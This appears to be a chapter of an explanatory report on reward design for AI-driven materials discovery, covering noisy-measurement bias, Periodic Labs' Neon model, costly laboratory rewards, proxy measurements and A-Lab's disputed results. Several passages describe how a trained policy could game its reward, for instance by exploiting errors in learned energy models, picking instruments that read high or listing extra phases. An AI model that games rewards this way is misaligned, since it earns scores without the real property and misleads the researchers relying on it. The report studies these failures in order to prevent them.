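Mulukutla and colleagues avoided weights by keeping five objectives separate. Their software looked for alloys that would increase the hypervolume, which is the size of the region of results already reached. With two properties, such as strength and elongation, each alloy covers a rectangle whose sides are those two values, and the hypervolume is the area the rectangles cover together. The soft and brittle alloys in the table cover 14,400 units. Adding the balanced alloy raises this to 22,950, while adding the brittle alloy to the other two adds only 450. The method finds a set of good compromises, and a person still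 has to choose one.

The reward also depends on how each property is defined. Mulukutla and colleagues report a tensile strength of about 1,480 MPa at 50% elongation, but they calculated it from true stress, which uses the specimen's shrinking cross-section. If the specimen had stretched by 50% at peak load, its ordinary tensile strength would be 1,480 / 1.5, or about 990 MPa. Their objectives included the ratio of tensile to yield strength, so using true stress would raise the score of alloys that stretch a long way before peak load.

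Researchers often find out what they want only after they see results. Khatamsaz and colleagues describe an earlier project on tungsten alloys for use above 2,000 °C. Alloys in the first batch had to have a yield strength above 50 MPa at that temperature. The team added ductility requirements in the second batch, lowered the strength limit to 40 MPa in the third to accommodate them, and replaced the simple limits with a combined score in the fourth. Khatamsaz and colleagues propose showing an expert pairs of alloys, asking which is better, and using software to infer which objective to pursue. So far they have tried this only in simulation, with a formula in place of the expert.

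Experts' choices can reveal what a formula leaves out. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026) compared experts' judgements with a numerical score for "flat bands", a feature of a crystal's electrons associated with magnetism and superconductivity. The experts disagreed with the score in 21% of their training judgements, while the estimated rate of mistaken labels was about 5%. They also tended to disagree in the same direction. The score required a band to stay flat over at least half of a set path, but the experts saw promise in some crystals with shorter flat stretches. A minimum elongation requirement for an alloy sets the same kind of sharp cutoff.

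A simple formula is at least easy to inspect. *SVGym (SciVerseGym)* (2026), a simulated environment for crystal discovery, uses

reward = 0.80 × stability + 0.10 × abundance + 0.10 × novelty.

The reward formula estimates abundance from the average atomic number, on the assumption that lighter elements are more common. Beryllium is lighter than iron but much rarer, so a search could earn some of this reward with an expensive material. The environment's developers present the formula as a reference for comparing methods and expect users to replace it.

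*Reward Engineering in AI-Driven Materials Discovery and Design* (Arroyave, 2026), an abstract for a conference talk, separates rewards for performance from rewards for knowledge. A performance reward scores the material, while a knowledge reward scores how much an experiment reduces uncertainty or explores untested possibilities. The knowledge reward keeps the search from settling too early. Arroyave also proposes a higher-level program that adjusts the balance between the two rewards as data arrives.

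*Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy* (2026) uses both a performance reward and a knowledge reward. The performance reward is the amount by which a new measurement beats the previous record, so the total depends only on the first and last records. The knowledge reward gives more weight to later reductions in uncertainty, so its total can differ from the total reduction in uncertainty. The paper therefore reports the final uncertainty and the prediction error separately, and does not treat a rising reward as proof of success.

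### Why the best reading is too high

Rewarding new records is also a problem when measurements are noisy, because a lucky reading can set a record that a later unlucky reading can't remove.

Take 100 alloys from the family described earlier, whose true strengths have a standard deviation of 50 MPa, and test each once with an error of 25 MPa. The readings then have a standard deviation of √(50² + 25²) = 55.9 MPa. If everything is normally distributed, the highest of 100 readings is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or 140 MPa. Only 80% of that is real on average, by the factor the Gaussian process used, so the winner's true strength is about 112 MPa above the mean. Its reading is 28 MPa too high. In general,

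average excess = c × e² / √(t² + e²),

where t is the spread of true strengths, e is the measurement error and c is 2.51 for 100 alloys.

This can happen even when every test works properly. The errors average zero over all 100 alloys, but the laboratory picks the winner partly because its error was positive. The excess grows with the size of the search, from about 17 MPa for the best of 10 alloys to 36 MPa for the best of 1,000. The winner also may not be the strongest alloy. The strongest of the 100 would on average be 125 MPa above the mean, which is about 13 MPa stronger than the alloy chosen by single readings.

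Retesting works because the new measurement errors did not affect which alloy was chosen. They are as likely to be negative as positive, so new tests of the winner should average 112 MPa above the mean. The laboratory has to leave out the first reading, because averaging it with one new test still gives a result 14 MPa too high.

Testing every alloy four times would also help, cutting the error of each average to 12.5 MPa and the excess to about 8 MPa, but it takes 400 tests. Testing each alloy once and the winner ten more times takes 110 tests and removes the excess from the winner's result. A laboratory that also wants to avoid missing the strongest alloy can retest the ten best. Choosing among the ten new averages brings back a smaller excess, so the final choice needs one more set of tests.

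Retesting corrects only random errors, not a gap like the one that favoured thick specimens.

BEAR's record reading of 75.2% shows the effect in real data. The structure that produced it, which the team named Palm, averaged 73.1% when they printed and crushed it again. Another structure, Willow, had never given the highest single reading but averaged 73.3% over 15 copies. The 0.2-point difference between the averages is small compared with the scatter of 0.9 points in each, so the two designs may be equally good. Both averages are still above balsa wood's 71.8%.

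## Periodic Labs: training a model on the results of experiments

In Bayesian optimisation, test results improve predictions for only one family of designs. Periodic Labs, a company founded in 2025, wants to train a large language model on experimental results so that work on one material could help with another. Its founders are Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led materials and chemistry research at Google DeepMind. They raised $300 million and built their first laboratory in Menlo Park, California.

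### Experiments in place of graders

Fedus and Cubuk explain the plan in an October 2025 interview, which The Cognitive Revolution published as *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*. Fedus says that developers currently train models with "math graders and code graders", and that a laboratory would supply "a physical reward function" instead. "Nature is our RL environment," he says. The model would read papers, run simulations and propose an experiment. Robots would carry out the experiment, and its result would determine the reward, even if a simulation had given a different result.

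*Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously* (Pandey, 2025) gives a staff member's account of the plan. The target is a superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance below a critical temperature. The model proposes a compound, such as Li2Be1Ga6Rh3. Either a simulation quickly estimates the compound's critical temperature, or robots make the compound and measure it. The reward rises with the critical temperature. According to Cubuk, the highest critical temperature recorded at ordinary pressure is about 135 kelvin, or −138 °C.

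Suppose the model proposes 16 compounds, and each compound's score is the temperature, in kelvin, at which it becomes superconducting. Fourteen never do and score 0, one scores 20 and one scores 60. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 15, so DeepSeek's GRPO formula gives an advantage of −0.33 to each failure, +1.00 to the compound that scored 20 and +3.67 to the one that scored 60. Training would then make the model more likely to propose the two superconductors and to repeat the reasoning that led to them.

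The first laboratory uses powder synthesis, in which a robot mixes powders of known materials and heats them in a furnace until they react. Cubuk compares the skill needed to that of a coffee-making robot at an airport. Cubuk also says the company could give the model "a very clear signal" that is "hard to hack" by measuring a material's ductility, toughness and strength.

### Reading X-ray patterns

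The training results that Periodic has made public concern an earlier step in the loop, which is working out what the furnace produced. A heated powder may contain the intended compound, leftover ingredients and several by-products. To identify them, a laboratory shines X-rays on the sample and records the angles at which they emerge most strongly. These angles depend on the spacing d between layers of atoms:

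wavelength = 2d sin θ.

With a common X-ray wavelength of 0.154 nanometres and layers 0.2 nanometres apart, θ is 22.6°, and the detector records a peak at twice that angle. Each crystalline substance, or phase, produces its own set of peaks. In a mixture the sets overlap, and an expert can take hours to separate them.

Rishabh Agarwal, a researcher at Periodic, described the company's training on this task at a conference in spring 2026. The model looks at a pattern, searches databases of crystal structures and names the phases it thinks are present. A procedure called refinement then calculates the pattern those phases should produce and adjusts it to fit the measured one. The quality of the fit determines the reward. Agarwal (2026) calls the task "(weakly) verifiable" in *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning*. One reason for caution is that each added phase gives refinement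 more numbers to adjust, so the best possible fit can only stay the same or improve. A reward for fit alone would therefore favour answers that list too many phases.

At the start of training, the model's best answer out of several scored about 63%, and its average was lower. During training, the average rose to about 63%, and the best-of-several score rose too. Agarwal concludes that the model became more consistent and also learned to solve problems it could not solve before.

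In September 2026 Periodic announced Neon, a model with about a trillion parameters. According to DeepTech深科技's *OpenAI前高管用Kimi训出万亿参数模型，部分能力超GPT-6，已接入材料实验室* (2026), Periodic started with the open model Kimi K2.6, trained it further on papers, code and laboratory data, then applied reinforcement learning with its own experimental data. On 134 difficult samples from real experiments, Neon succeeded 55.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the original Kimi model. Neon also beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which used the same scientific tools.

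Periodic built the test and the tools, and trained Neon on data from its own laboratory. With 134 samples, the 95% margin of error on Neon's score is about 8 percentage points. Fable 5.1 scored about 40%, according to 网易's *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026), apparently without training on Periodic's data. Much of Neon's gain over Kimi may therefore come from general skill with tools and long tasks. Neon also came first on a second test of 198 problems, from chemical systems that Periodic had kept out of the training data, but the company says this test was easier.

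The rest of the plan is less advanced:

| Part of the plan | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reading X-ray patterns | Periodic has trained a model and published scores on its own tests |
| Running the laboratory day and night | Periodic says it now does this |
| Planning experiments and writing recipes | Periodic says this work is under way |
| Rewards for strength, ductility and toughness | Cubuk described them as an aim in 2025 |

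Contrary Research, an investor's research arm, wrote in June 2026 that the company's proposed valuation rested on early commercial progress rather than a demonstrated scientific breakthrough. Neon's scores show that reinforcement learning can work on real laboratory data, but not yet that a model can learn to propose better materials from the results of its own experiments.

### From superconductors to strength

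Cubuk's technical reason for starting with superconductors is that their critical temperature usually depends more on the crystal itself than on its defects or the arrangement of its grains. Researchers can therefore learn something about a compound even from a rough, impure sample made by a robot.

Strength depends on those details, and a pore or a brittle particle can make an alloy break early. Magnets are an intermediate case, because the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism depends mainly on its crystal, but its resistance to being demagnetised depends heavily on its grains.

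Much of the laboratory would be useful for both superconductors and structural alloys, including the robots, the records and a model that can identify phases. An alloy project would also need to control grain size and make solid pieces large enough for pulling tests, whereas heating powder often produces a porous pellet. A single number can rank superconductors reasonably well, but a structural alloy has to be judged on several properties at once.

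Researchers can also get a material's critical temperature wrong. In 2023 a South Korean group claimed that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature. Other researchers traced a sudden drop in its resistance to copper sulphide, an impurity. A reward based on that drop would have been a false positive. Identifying the phases in the sample is one way to catch this kind of error.

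### The gap in the number of rewards

R1-Zero's training used 5,324,800 scored attempts. Radical AI reported 1,200 alloys in six months:

5,324,800 / 1,200 = 4,437 periods of six months, or about 2,200 years.

Radical AI hopes to reach 100 alloys a day. At that rate the same number would take 53,248 days, or 146 years.

R1-Zero's total comes from one large training run, and a smaller run could still be useful. A run of 100 steps, with 8 tasks per step and 8 attempts per task, would need 6,400 rewards. Collecting them would take 2.7 years at Radical AI's reported rate, or 64 days at 100 a day. It is not known whether a run this short could teach a model anything general about materials.

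*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the same gap between program search and biomedicine, where tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative. Agarwal accepts that laboratory rewards will never be as plentiful as those for mathematics or code, and says developers will again have to worry about how much a model learns from each piece of data.

### Getting more from each experiment

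An experiment can return more information than a pass or a fail. Information is measured in bits, where one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If 5% of programs pass their tests, each result carries on average 0.29 bits. For a strength measurement, the corresponding figure is

½ log₂(1 + t²/e²),

where t is the spread of true strengths and e is the measurement error, both normally distributed. With a spread of 50 MPa and an error of 4 MPa, that comes to 3.6 bits, about 13 times as much as the program test. With an error of 25 MPa it is only 1.2 bits.

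Even if training used all of that information, a factor of 13 would only reduce 146 years to about 11. A tensile test also records a whole curve, and an X-ray pattern shows which phases formed, but reducing these results to a single reward number loses most of this information. A model can use the lost information if it reads the full results before making its next proposal, or if it learns to predict them.

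Fedus says in 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) that Periodic wants a complete record of each experiment's hypothesis, procedure and outcome. Without that context, a twenty-year-old set of simulation results is almost useless, because nobody can tell what the people who produced it were trying to do or whether they succeeded. The company once asked its scientists to wear cameras in the laboratory. They disliked it, so the company switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

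Old results can supply new rewards when the task is to interpret them, because an X-ray pattern stays the same however often the model tries to read it. With 1,200 stored patterns, matching the total number of attempts in R1-Zero's training would require 4,437 attempts at each pattern, or about 277 groups of 16. That is within the hundreds or thousands of repeats that Lambert describes. Reusing stored patterns also lets Periodic train Neon while new samples are still in the furnace. The model's attempts then become a large cost alongside the measurements, because a single attempt can last over an hour. At its highest setting, Neon costs a little over $4 per problem, roughly a hundred times the cost of an attempt in R1-Zero's training.

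The method doesn't work for inventing recipes, since a new recipe has no stored result. A developer can still learn from recipes that an older version of the model proposed, by weighting each result with the ratio

probability under the current model / probability under the older model.

If the current model would choose a recipe 10% of the time and the older model chose it 2% of the time, that recipe gets a weight of 5. As the two models drift apart, a few results dominate. Suppose 99 of 100 old experiments have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), gives 3.9, so the hundred old experiments are worth about four new ones.

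Slow experiments make this worse. R1-Zero's weights changed about every 69 seconds. If training continued at that pace during a six-hour experiment, the version of the model that proposed the experiment would be about 315 updates old when the result arrived. Agarwal therefore thinks laboratory rewards require training methods that tolerate attempts from much older versions of the model.

### Predictors, simulations and more laboratories

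A developer can also train a predictor on past experiments and use it to choose which proposed materials to make. Suppose its predictions correlate at 0.5 with the true results. If the model proposes 1,000 alloys and the laboratory makes only the one with the highest prediction, that alloy will on average be 1.6 standard deviations better than the typical proposal. Without the predictor, the laboratory would have to make and test about 12 alloys to find one as good, even with perfect measurements.

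A predictor saves effort only while its predictions correlate with experimental results. It acts as a reward model, so a policy trained against it will move towards outputs that it wrongly scores highly. New materials also differ from those the predictor learned from. Cubuk says that accuracy on unfamiliar cases improves with more data, but sometimes so slowly that reaching a goal could take centuries. Published data may also not be good enough to start from. Reported values for formation enthalpy, the energy involved in assembling a compound from its elements, are so noisy that a model trained on them cannot usefully predict the value for the next compound.

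Agarwal proposes combining rewards that differ in speed and accuracy. A neural network that approximates physics produces a result in minutes, a simulation takes minutes or hours, and an experiment takes several hours. Early training could use the first two, and experiments could then correct their errors. If this training raised the share of successful recipes from 1% to 10%, the laboratory would need an average of 10 experiments per success instead of 100. The benefit depends on how closely the simulated reward matches the measured one.

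More laboratories would produce more rewards a day but would not make each reward cheaper. A hundred laboratories, each making 100 alloys a day, could produce as many rewards in 532 days as R1-Zero received in training. Mulukutla and colleagues' alloys cost a few hundred dollars each, and at $200 each, that many alloys would cost more than $1 billion. If every sample took a day, the model would also have to learn from 532 batches of 10,000 results, whereas R1-Zero learned from 10,400 batches of 512.

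Measurements differ between laboratories, so a policy that could choose where to send an alloy could raise its reward by choosing a machine that gives high readings. Assigning samples at random would prevent this. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that robots that work around the clock still need people to repair them.

These savings can partly multiply, so 146 years is not a forecast. But the largest saving, reusing a measurement thousands of times, applies to analysis. To train a model to propose materials, a laboratory would have to rely on predictors and simulations for most of its rewards, and use its experiments to check and correct them.

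A company that wants just one better alloy may not need to train a language model and can use Bayesian optimisation instead. Training a language model is worth the extra cost if what it learns transfers to other problems. Fedus calls it an open question how well a model trained on superconductors would do with magnets, and suspects the answer may be different for fluid mechanics. Transfer to the toughness of steel would have to be tested separately.

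### Theories and measured properties

Some critics doubt that science offers verifiable rewards. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* that it can take decades or centuries to find out whether a theory is right. Ancient Athenians rejected the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun because nearby stars should then appear to shift during the year, a shift astronomers first measured in 1838. When Copernicus revived the idea in 1543, his model predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the Earth-centred model, so a reward for accurate prediction would have favoured the wrong theory.

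This is a strong objection to training a model to make great conceptual advances, and so to the broadest reading of Periodic's aim of creating an "AI scientist". It is a much weaker objection to training a model to improve a measured property. A tensile test can establish in less than a minute that an alloy yields at 1,100 MPa, whether or not anyone can explain why. Likewise, a material that superconducts at 200 kelvin would be a discovery even if the theory behind its design were wrong.

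Part of the objection still applies, because a laboratory has to choose which materials to pursue. A new family of alloys may start at a strength of 400 MPa when an old one has reached 1,000, and become better only after years of work on its processing. A reward for strength alone would steer the policy away from the new family, much as a reward for accuracy would have counted against Copernicus. The Darwin Gödel Machine handled a similar problem by keeping lower-scoring agents in its archive. A laboratory could likewise reserve some experiments for weak but unusual alloys, though nobody can know in advance which of them are worth funding.

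Some properties also take a long time to measure. Power station designers need to know how much a hot steel will stretch over 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years. A quick strength test can't replace that measurement, and a shorter test at a higher temperature is also only a proxy.

### The same recipe, a different metal

A more practical difficulty is that the written recipe doesn't fully determine the result. The order of the steps alone can change it. If a laboratory rolls a metal cold and then heats it, the heat removes much of the hardening caused by rolling and leaves the metal soft. If it heats the metal first and then rolls it cold, the metal stays hard and less ductile. The composition and the two steps are the same in both cases, so a policy that chose only the composition would receive two different rewards for what looked like one action.

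Recipes also leave out details. Fedus says that a phrase such as "we synthesised this material" leaves a million degrees of freedom unspecified, and that two research groups can draw different conclusions from the same experiment. One of Periodic's engineers found published values for a single physical property that spanned many orders of magnitude. Papers rarely report failures, so a model trained on papers has little evidence about where a method stops working. A laboratory that records every setting and every failed experiment can avoid some of these problems, which is one of Periodic's better arguments for running its own.

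It can't remove them all. Furnaces and vacuum chambers pick up residue from earlier samples. Titanium absorbs oxygen when it is hot, which makes it stronger and more brittle, so a slow leak would raise the strength reward for any recipe with a long heating step. The policy might learn to heat everything for longer. The measured gain in strength would be real, but the recipe would fail in a furnace without the leak.

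Instruments drift too, and GRPO can turn a small drift into a large training signal. Suppose a laboratory tests 16 equally strong alloys. The first eight read 500 MPa, then the machine drifts and the other eight read 510. The mean is 505 and the standard deviation is 5, so the first eight receive an advantage of −1 and the rest +1. Training would favour the second eight even though they are no stronger. If the machine had drifted before the first test, all 16 readings would have risen equally and the advantages would have been zero.

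Laboratories can therefore reduce the damage by testing the alloys in a group close together and in random order, and by including a reference material such as Nimonic 75 in every batch. Dividing by a fixed number of megapascals instead of the group's standard deviation would also stop the training program from magnifying tiny differences.

### Finding out why a sample failed

When an experiment fails, the training program must determine which of the model's choices to discourage, which is known as the credit assignment problem. If the furnace appears to produce the wrong substance, the intended compound may be impossible to make, the temperature may have been too low, the powder may have been damp, the thermometer may have been wrong, or the compound may be present but misidentified. GRPO gives the whole attempt one advantage, so it discourages a good choice of elements as much as a bad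 choice of temperature.

A single failure says surprisingly little about the compound. Suppose 30% of the compounds that a model proposes can be made, and that a recipe for one of these works 40% of the time. After one failure, the probability that the compound can be made is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) = 20%.

Recording the compound as impossible after one failed attempt would be wrong 20% of the time. The chance that it can be made falls to 13% after a second failure with an independent recipe, and to 3% after five. If all five samples went through the same faulty furnace, however, the later failures add almost no evidence.

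Patel's history of astronomy contains the same problem. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed, they again looked for a planet, but Einstein showed in 1915 that the theory needed replacing. In both cases, astronomers could tell from the observations that something was wrong, but not whether it was the theory or their list of planets.

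In code, a large number of attempts can solve much of this problem, because if a useful step appears in thousands of programs, accidental failures elsewhere tend to average out. A laboratory with a few hundred samples has to learn more from each failure, and the X-ray pattern helps. Unreacted powder suggests that the furnace was too cool or the heating too short, so a model that can read the pattern could change the temperature. A different compound suggests that the ingredients tend to form another arrangement, so the model could change the composition. Neon's present task is therefore more useful than it might seem, given how far it is from the original plan.

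The laboratory can also make a compound it already knows how to make, in the same furnace on the same day. If that synthesis also fails, the equipment is the more likely cause, and the training program should discard the rewards from that batch. If one sample in ten is such a control, a laboratory that makes 100 samples a day has 90 left for new proposals.

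## Hardness, simulation and software readings in place of direct measurement

Tensile test results take about two weeks to arrive, and each test destroys a carefully machined bar. A laboratory that needs hundreds of results often scores a substitute that is easier to obtain, such as hardness measured from a dent in the surface, an energy calculated by simulation, or a computer program's reading of an X-ray pattern. Each substitute adds a step between the reward and the property an engineer wants, so a material can score well without having that property.

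### Pressing a diamond into the metal

Hardness is a material's resistance to being dented. In the Vickers test, a machine presses a diamond pyramid into a polished patch of metal with a set force, and a microscope then measures the diagonal of the square dent. The hardness is

HV = 1.854 × F / d²,

where F is the force in kilograms-force and d is the diagonal in millimetres. If a force of 10 kilograms leaves a dent 0.30 mm across, the hardness is 18.54 / 0.09 = 206. A reading takes about a minute, and a sample the size of a thumbnail has room for dozens.

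Harder metals are usually stronger, because the metal has to deform permanently to make room for the diamond tip. The surrounding metal confines the metal under the tip, so the pressure there must reach roughly three times the stress that would permanently deform an unconfined bar. A hardness of 206 corresponds to a pressure of about 2,020 MPa, which suggests a strength of about 670 MPa.

That figure is neither the yield strength nor the tensile strength, because the diamond hardens the metal as it sinks in, about as much as an 8% stretch would. Suppose one metal yields at 250 MPa and hardens to 500 MPa after an 8% stretch, while a second, cold-worked metal yields at 500 MPa and barely hardens further. Both have a hardness of about 153, although the first yields at half the stress and will probably stretch much further before it breaks.

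Another reason hardness is a poor guide to ductility is that the diamond indenter squeezes the metal and tends to hold small cracks shut, while a tensile test pulls them open. Window glass is harder than most structural steels, but it has almost no ductility.

A dent also can't reveal much about fatigue, in which repeated loads break a part that could easily bear any one of them. Fatigue cracks often start at a pore or a scratch, and a dent tests well under a cubic millimetre of metal, whereas the gauge length of the example bar contains 5,000. Measuring the total volume of pores helps only partly, because it doesn't show how large each pore is. Fabbaloo's *Knowledge Guided AI Designs Stronger, More Printable Metal Alloys* describes an aluminium alloy for 3D printing with a hardness of 128.3 and, at the best printer settings, only 0.03% defects. If those defects were all pores, a 5,000 mm³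 piece would contain 1.5 mm³ of them. That volume could be about 23,000 pores a twentieth of a millimetre wide, or a single pore 1.4 mm wide, which would be much more likely to start a crack.

### Toronto's printable alloys

In 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto reported a search for 3D-printable alloys of nickel, cobalt and chromium for jet engines and power stations. Ajay Talbot, a doctoral student, was the lead author of their paper in *npj Advanced Manufacturing*. According to U of T Engineering, little data existed on such alloys for a model to learn from, so the team used a self-driving laboratory and found six promising alloys within a few weeks.

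Printing and hardness testing suit such searches because both are quick. In a similar project, Nelaturu, Hattrick-Simpers and colleagues printed more than 200 alloys from two other families to find ones with a desired hardness. Tensile tests on one bar of each alloy would have cost about €29,000 at Measurlabs' prices and required enough metal to make each bar.

One of the Toronto alloys contains 12% nickel, 62% cobalt and 26% chromium. In tests of how well alloys stay hard at up to 600 °C, it beat Inconel 625, a standard nickel alloy with more than ten elements, by 4.5%. Because hardness is inversely proportional to the square of the dent's diagonal, a 4.5% gain in hardness makes a dent only 2.2% narrower, which is less than 0.007 mm for the 0.30 mm dent above.

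A lead that small could be mostly luck. If 30 alloys were all exactly as hard as Inconel 625 and each reading had a random error of 2%, the alloy with the highest reading would on average appear about 4% harder than Inconel 625.

Another alloy, with 36% nickel, 14% cobalt and 50% chromium, outperformed Inconel 625 by 85% in oxidation resistance at up to 1,000 °C. The team measured oxidation separately, and a search that rewarded only hardness would not have favored this alloy.

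Rewarding hardness alone could also favour worse alloys. Chromium-rich alloys of this kind can form sigma phase, a hard and brittle compound, so an alloy could become both harder and easier to crack. Cracks that form during printing may not lower the hardness reading if the diamond lands between them. According to Lab Manager's *AI-Driven Lab Discovers 3D-Printable Alloys for Extreme Heat*, the Toronto search considered whether each alloy could be manufactured, which guards against some of these failures. To catch the others, a laboratory would have to run tensile and fatigue tests on the finalists. That is affordable with six alloys, since ten tensile tests of each would cost about €8,800.

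### Calculating whether a crystal is stable

A simulation needs no sample. Density functional theory (DFT) uses an approximate form of quantum mechanics to calculate a crystal's energy from the types and positions of its atoms. A calculation that uses 32 processor cores for an hour costs $1.60 at the price assumed earlier for running program tests, whereas each of Mulukutla and colleagues' alloys cost a few hundred dollars.

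Researchers often use these energies to estimate whether a compound is stable. A compound tends to break up if its atoms would have less energy as a mixture of other substances. Suppose the elements A and B are assigned zero energy, and a known compound AB has an energy of −0.50 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A proposed compound A₃B competes with a mixture of A and AB in which half the atoms belong to AB, so the mixture's energy is −0.25 eV per atom. If DFT gives −0.20 eV per atom for A₃B, the compound is 0.05 eV per atom above the mixture.

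The lowest energies available at each composition form a boundary called the convex hull, and A₃B has an energy above the hull of 0.05 eV per atom. A compound on the hull is stable at absolute zero. One slightly above it may still last indefinitely once formed, as diamond does. Researchers commonly treat 0.1 eV per atom as the limit for compounds that a laboratory might make.

*MAT-PREF* (Leung, Kim and Park, 2026) trains a language model on precalculated energies from the Materials Project, a public database. One question is which replacement for the strontium in SrTiO₃ gives the lowest formation energy. The database gives −3.510 eV per atom for calcium, −3.470 for barium, −3.120 for lead and −2.450 for cadmium, so answering calcium earns a reward of 1 and the other answers earn 0.

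The reinforcement learning took 113 steps, each with 64 questions and 8 answers per question, for a total of 57,856 rewards. The whole training process cost less than $50. At $200 per experiment, the same number of laboratory rewards would have cost $11.6 million.

The model had 8 billion weights and was first trained to imitate written explanations. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy from 47.9% to 71.6% on crystal families absent from training. A model nearly 30 times as large scored 45.4% without this training. The gain was smaller, from 50.2% to 60.0%, on questions about the band gap, an electrical property, of crystals that had appeared in training only in questions about energy.

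The model could do little to exploit errors in the database, because it could only choose among three or four listed answers. Leung and colleagues also dropped energy questions whose best two answers were less than 0.02 eV apart, so that small errors in the calculations would rarely change which answer was right.

### Crystals that fool the energy model

CrystalFormer generates new crystals. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, using other machine-learning models to supply the rewards, including one for energy above the hull. After this training, it proposed more stable crystals. It also found some that combined a large dielectric constant with a wide band gap, two properties that usually conflict.

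A learned energy model can predict in a fraction of a second what DFT takes much longer to calculate, but a search for the lowest predicted energy tends to select crystals whose energy the model underestimates. Suppose a generator proposes 10,000 crystals whose true energies average 0.20 eV above the hull with a standard deviation of 0.05 eV, and the predictions have a random error of 0.03 eV. By the formula given earlier for the best of many noisy readings, the winning crystal will on average appear to be 0.024 eV below the hull, which would make it a new stable compound, but its true energy will be about 0.035 eV above the hull.

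Training can make this worse because the errors are not purely random. *MatOS* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for materials research, links the force errors of 11 learned models to particular arrangements of neighbouring atoms. A generator wrongly rewarded for one of these arrangements could repeat it in crystal after crystal, just as Egashira and colleagues' models kept writing "python". A learned model trained without examples of nearly touching atoms may also predict a very low energy for them when the true energy is very high.

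DFT calculations can also be wrong. A-Lab, a robot laboratory at Berkeley, tried to make 57 compounds that were stable or nearly stable according to DFT. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) suspect that errors in the calculated energies caused three of the failures. One was YbMoO₄, which looked stable because the Materials Project's calculations underestimated the stability of a competing oxide, Yb₂O₃.

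The same thing would happen in the example above if DFT put the energy of AB at −0.30 eV instead of −0.50. The energy of the mixture would rise to −0.15, and A₃B would move from 0.05 eV above the hull to 0.05 below it. One wrong energy can therefore create false rewards for many compounds that compete with the same substance. A-Lab took its targets from a database, and nobody had trained a generator on these energies, so the failures show that gaps exist but not that a policy exploited them. DeepSeek's experience with its learned helpfulness model shows that a policy can exploit such gaps when it is trained against them.

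A common safeguard is to recalculate the generator's best crystals with DFT, discard those that fail, and add the results to the learned model's training data. A generator can also apply chemical constraints before anyone runs a calculation. *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world* (Winn, 2026) describes CrysVCD, an addition to generative models meant to keep their proposals stable and practical.

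### Rewards for accurate physics

When a trusted solution already exists, developers don't need a learned model to provide the reward. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, trained language models to write programs that solve equations for processes such as fluid flow. Their reward is

R = V × exp(−E/T₁) × exp(−D/T₂).

V is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right format, and 0 otherwise. E is the relative error against a hidden reference solution. D is the difference between how closely the program's answer and the reference solution satisfy the equation. T₁ and T₂ set how quickly the reward falls as E and D grow. If T₁ is 0.1, an error of 1% multiplies the reward by 0.90 and an error of 10% multiplies it by 0.37.

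A program that returns zero everywhere still runs, so V is 1. Zero also satisfies many of these equations exactly, so a reward for satisfying the equation would give this useless program the full reward. But its error against the reference is 100%, which multiplies the reward by less than 0.0001. The reference is a numerical approximation and doesn't satisfy the equation exactly, so under D the program loses reward for satisfying the equation more closely than the reference does.

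The full reward did 8 to 13 percentage points better than a reward for V alone and reduced the error by 38%. However, the method needs a reliable reference solution, and a material that nobody has made has no measured result to use as one.

### How A-Lab read its X-ray patterns

A-Lab tested its predictions by making the compounds. Chemistry World (2024) recounts that in November 2023 A-Lab's team reported producing 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. Robots mixed powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and X-rayed it for eight minutes.

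A-Lab then used software to identify what the robots had made. A neural network compared the X-ray pattern with simulated patterns of known and predicted compounds. The software ran 100 versions of the network, each with half of its connections randomly switched off, and chose the compound that came up most often. A second program then did the refinement, the fitting step that Periodic also uses. The team had trained this program by reinforcement learning to minimize the difference between the calculated and measured patterns. If the target appeared to make up more than half of the powder, A-Lab stopped looking for a better recipe.

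Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, pointed out serious problems with the analysis. Palgrave then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others on a full reanalysis. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined 36 compounds that the original paper classed as full successes and found at least one problem with 35 of them:

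| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits too badly to prove anything | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted ordering, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two or more elements share positions at random. The properties of ordered crystals are much easier to calculate, so the Materials Project represents its compounds as ordered even when the real material may be partly disordered.

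One of the claimed compounds was Mg₃NiO₄. If its magnesium and nickel atoms were ordered as predicted, the X-ray pattern would have an extra peak near 21.1°, but Leeman and colleagues found none. The size of the crystal's repeating unit also fits a random mixture. It is 0.4214 nanometres in pure magnesium oxide, 0.4172 in nickel oxide and 0.4203 in the sample. If the size changes in proportion to the composition, the share of magnesium among the metal atoms is

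(0.4203 − 0.4172) / (0.4214 − 0.4172) = 74%,

which is close to the 75% in the recipe. The two oxides had apparently dissolved into each other to form a material that chemists had studied for years.

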